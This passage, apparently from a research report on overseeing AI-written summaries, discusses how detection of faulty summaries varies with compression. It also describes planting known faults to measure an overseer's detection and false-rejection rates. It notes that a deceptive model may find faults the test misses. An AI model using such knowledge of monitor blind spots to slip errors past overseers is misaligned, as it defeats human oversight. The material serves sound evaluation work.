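| Honest summary, grade | High, medium, low | Low, high, low | High, medium, low | Same at all three |
| Article, yes or no | High, medium, low | Low, high, low | Low, low, low | Same at all three |
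| Article, grade | High, medium, low | Low, high, low | High, high, high | Same at all three |

Robertson and Koyejo preregistered a prediction of steady decline, and later attributed the inverted U to too little or too much variety. If variety is the cause, the peak should appear whatever question the overseer answers.

The predictions for a saturated question come from the model in which writers choose facts at random. An overseer with the article would nearly always say yes to a half-invented summary, because the real half is enough to identify the events. An overseer who graded the same summary would find that the article supports only half of it, whatever the summary's length. If the overseer has an honest summary instead of the article, grades should become less informative as compression rises, but the decline should be smaller if honest writers mostly agree on which facts matter.

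A peak in only the first row would therefore suggest that the question explains it, while the same peak in all four rows would support the explanation based on variety. If detection didn't change with length in any row, the compression ratio was probably a proxy for the task. The results may well combine several of these patterns, and a different fault, such as a single changed number, could produce another pattern.

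With one set of articles, a higher ratio always means a shorter summary. To separate the effects of ratio and length, the experimenters could add 5,000-word articles with summaries of 500 and 250 words. Their ratios would be 10:1 and 20:1, the same as for the 100-word and 50-word summaries of the shorter articles. If detection depends on the ratio, it should be about the same for a 100-word and a 500-word summary at 10:1. A peer comparison should work better with the 500-word summary if detection depends on the amount of information.

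The same data would also allow a fair comparison of the measures. The experimenters could calculate the effective rank, the estimated bits, the coverage of each kind of fact and the discrimination of each source in every condition. They would then use each measure to predict detection in conditions not used to fit the curve. The length ratio and a simple average would serve as baselines. With thousands of summaries and several lengths per article, a measure would have to beat the length ratio by much more than 0.003, which was the effective rank's margin.

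### Planting known faults

An evaluator who only needs to know whether one overseer can handle one task can measure detection directly, without a general predictor. The evaluator can take outputs that a person has carefully checked against their sources, damage copies of some, and mix these with intact ones. The share of damaged outputs that the overseer rejects measures detection. The share of intact outputs it rejects is just as important. If 20 of 1,000 real outputs are degraded, an overseer that catches 80% of them and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones would flag 16 degraded outputs and 49 good ones.

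The planted faults should be those that would do the most harm in that task, such as a missing drug allergy in a medical note or a misreported result in a peer review. The evaluator should also make harmless edits to the intact outputs, so that the overseer can't succeed just by noticing that someone has changed the text. The results apply only to faults like the planted ones, and a model that sets out to deceive may find others. The evaluator should repeat the test whenever the writing model or the overseer changes.

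Suppose an overseer catches 80 of 100 planted faults. The 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true detection rate is probably between 72% and 88%. At the same detection rate, the margin would be about 16 points with 25 planted faults and about 4 with 400. Detection rates can also differ widely between types of fault. If half the 100 outputs were vague and half had a changed number, the overseer might have caught 48 of the 50 vague ones but only 32 of the 50 with a changed number.

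Even an overseer that catches all of 60 planted faults could still be missing up to 5% of such faults. Comparing two lengths takes many more outputs. An evaluator would need about 290 planted faults at each length to have an 80% chance of confirming that detection falls from 80% for long summaries to 70% for short ones.
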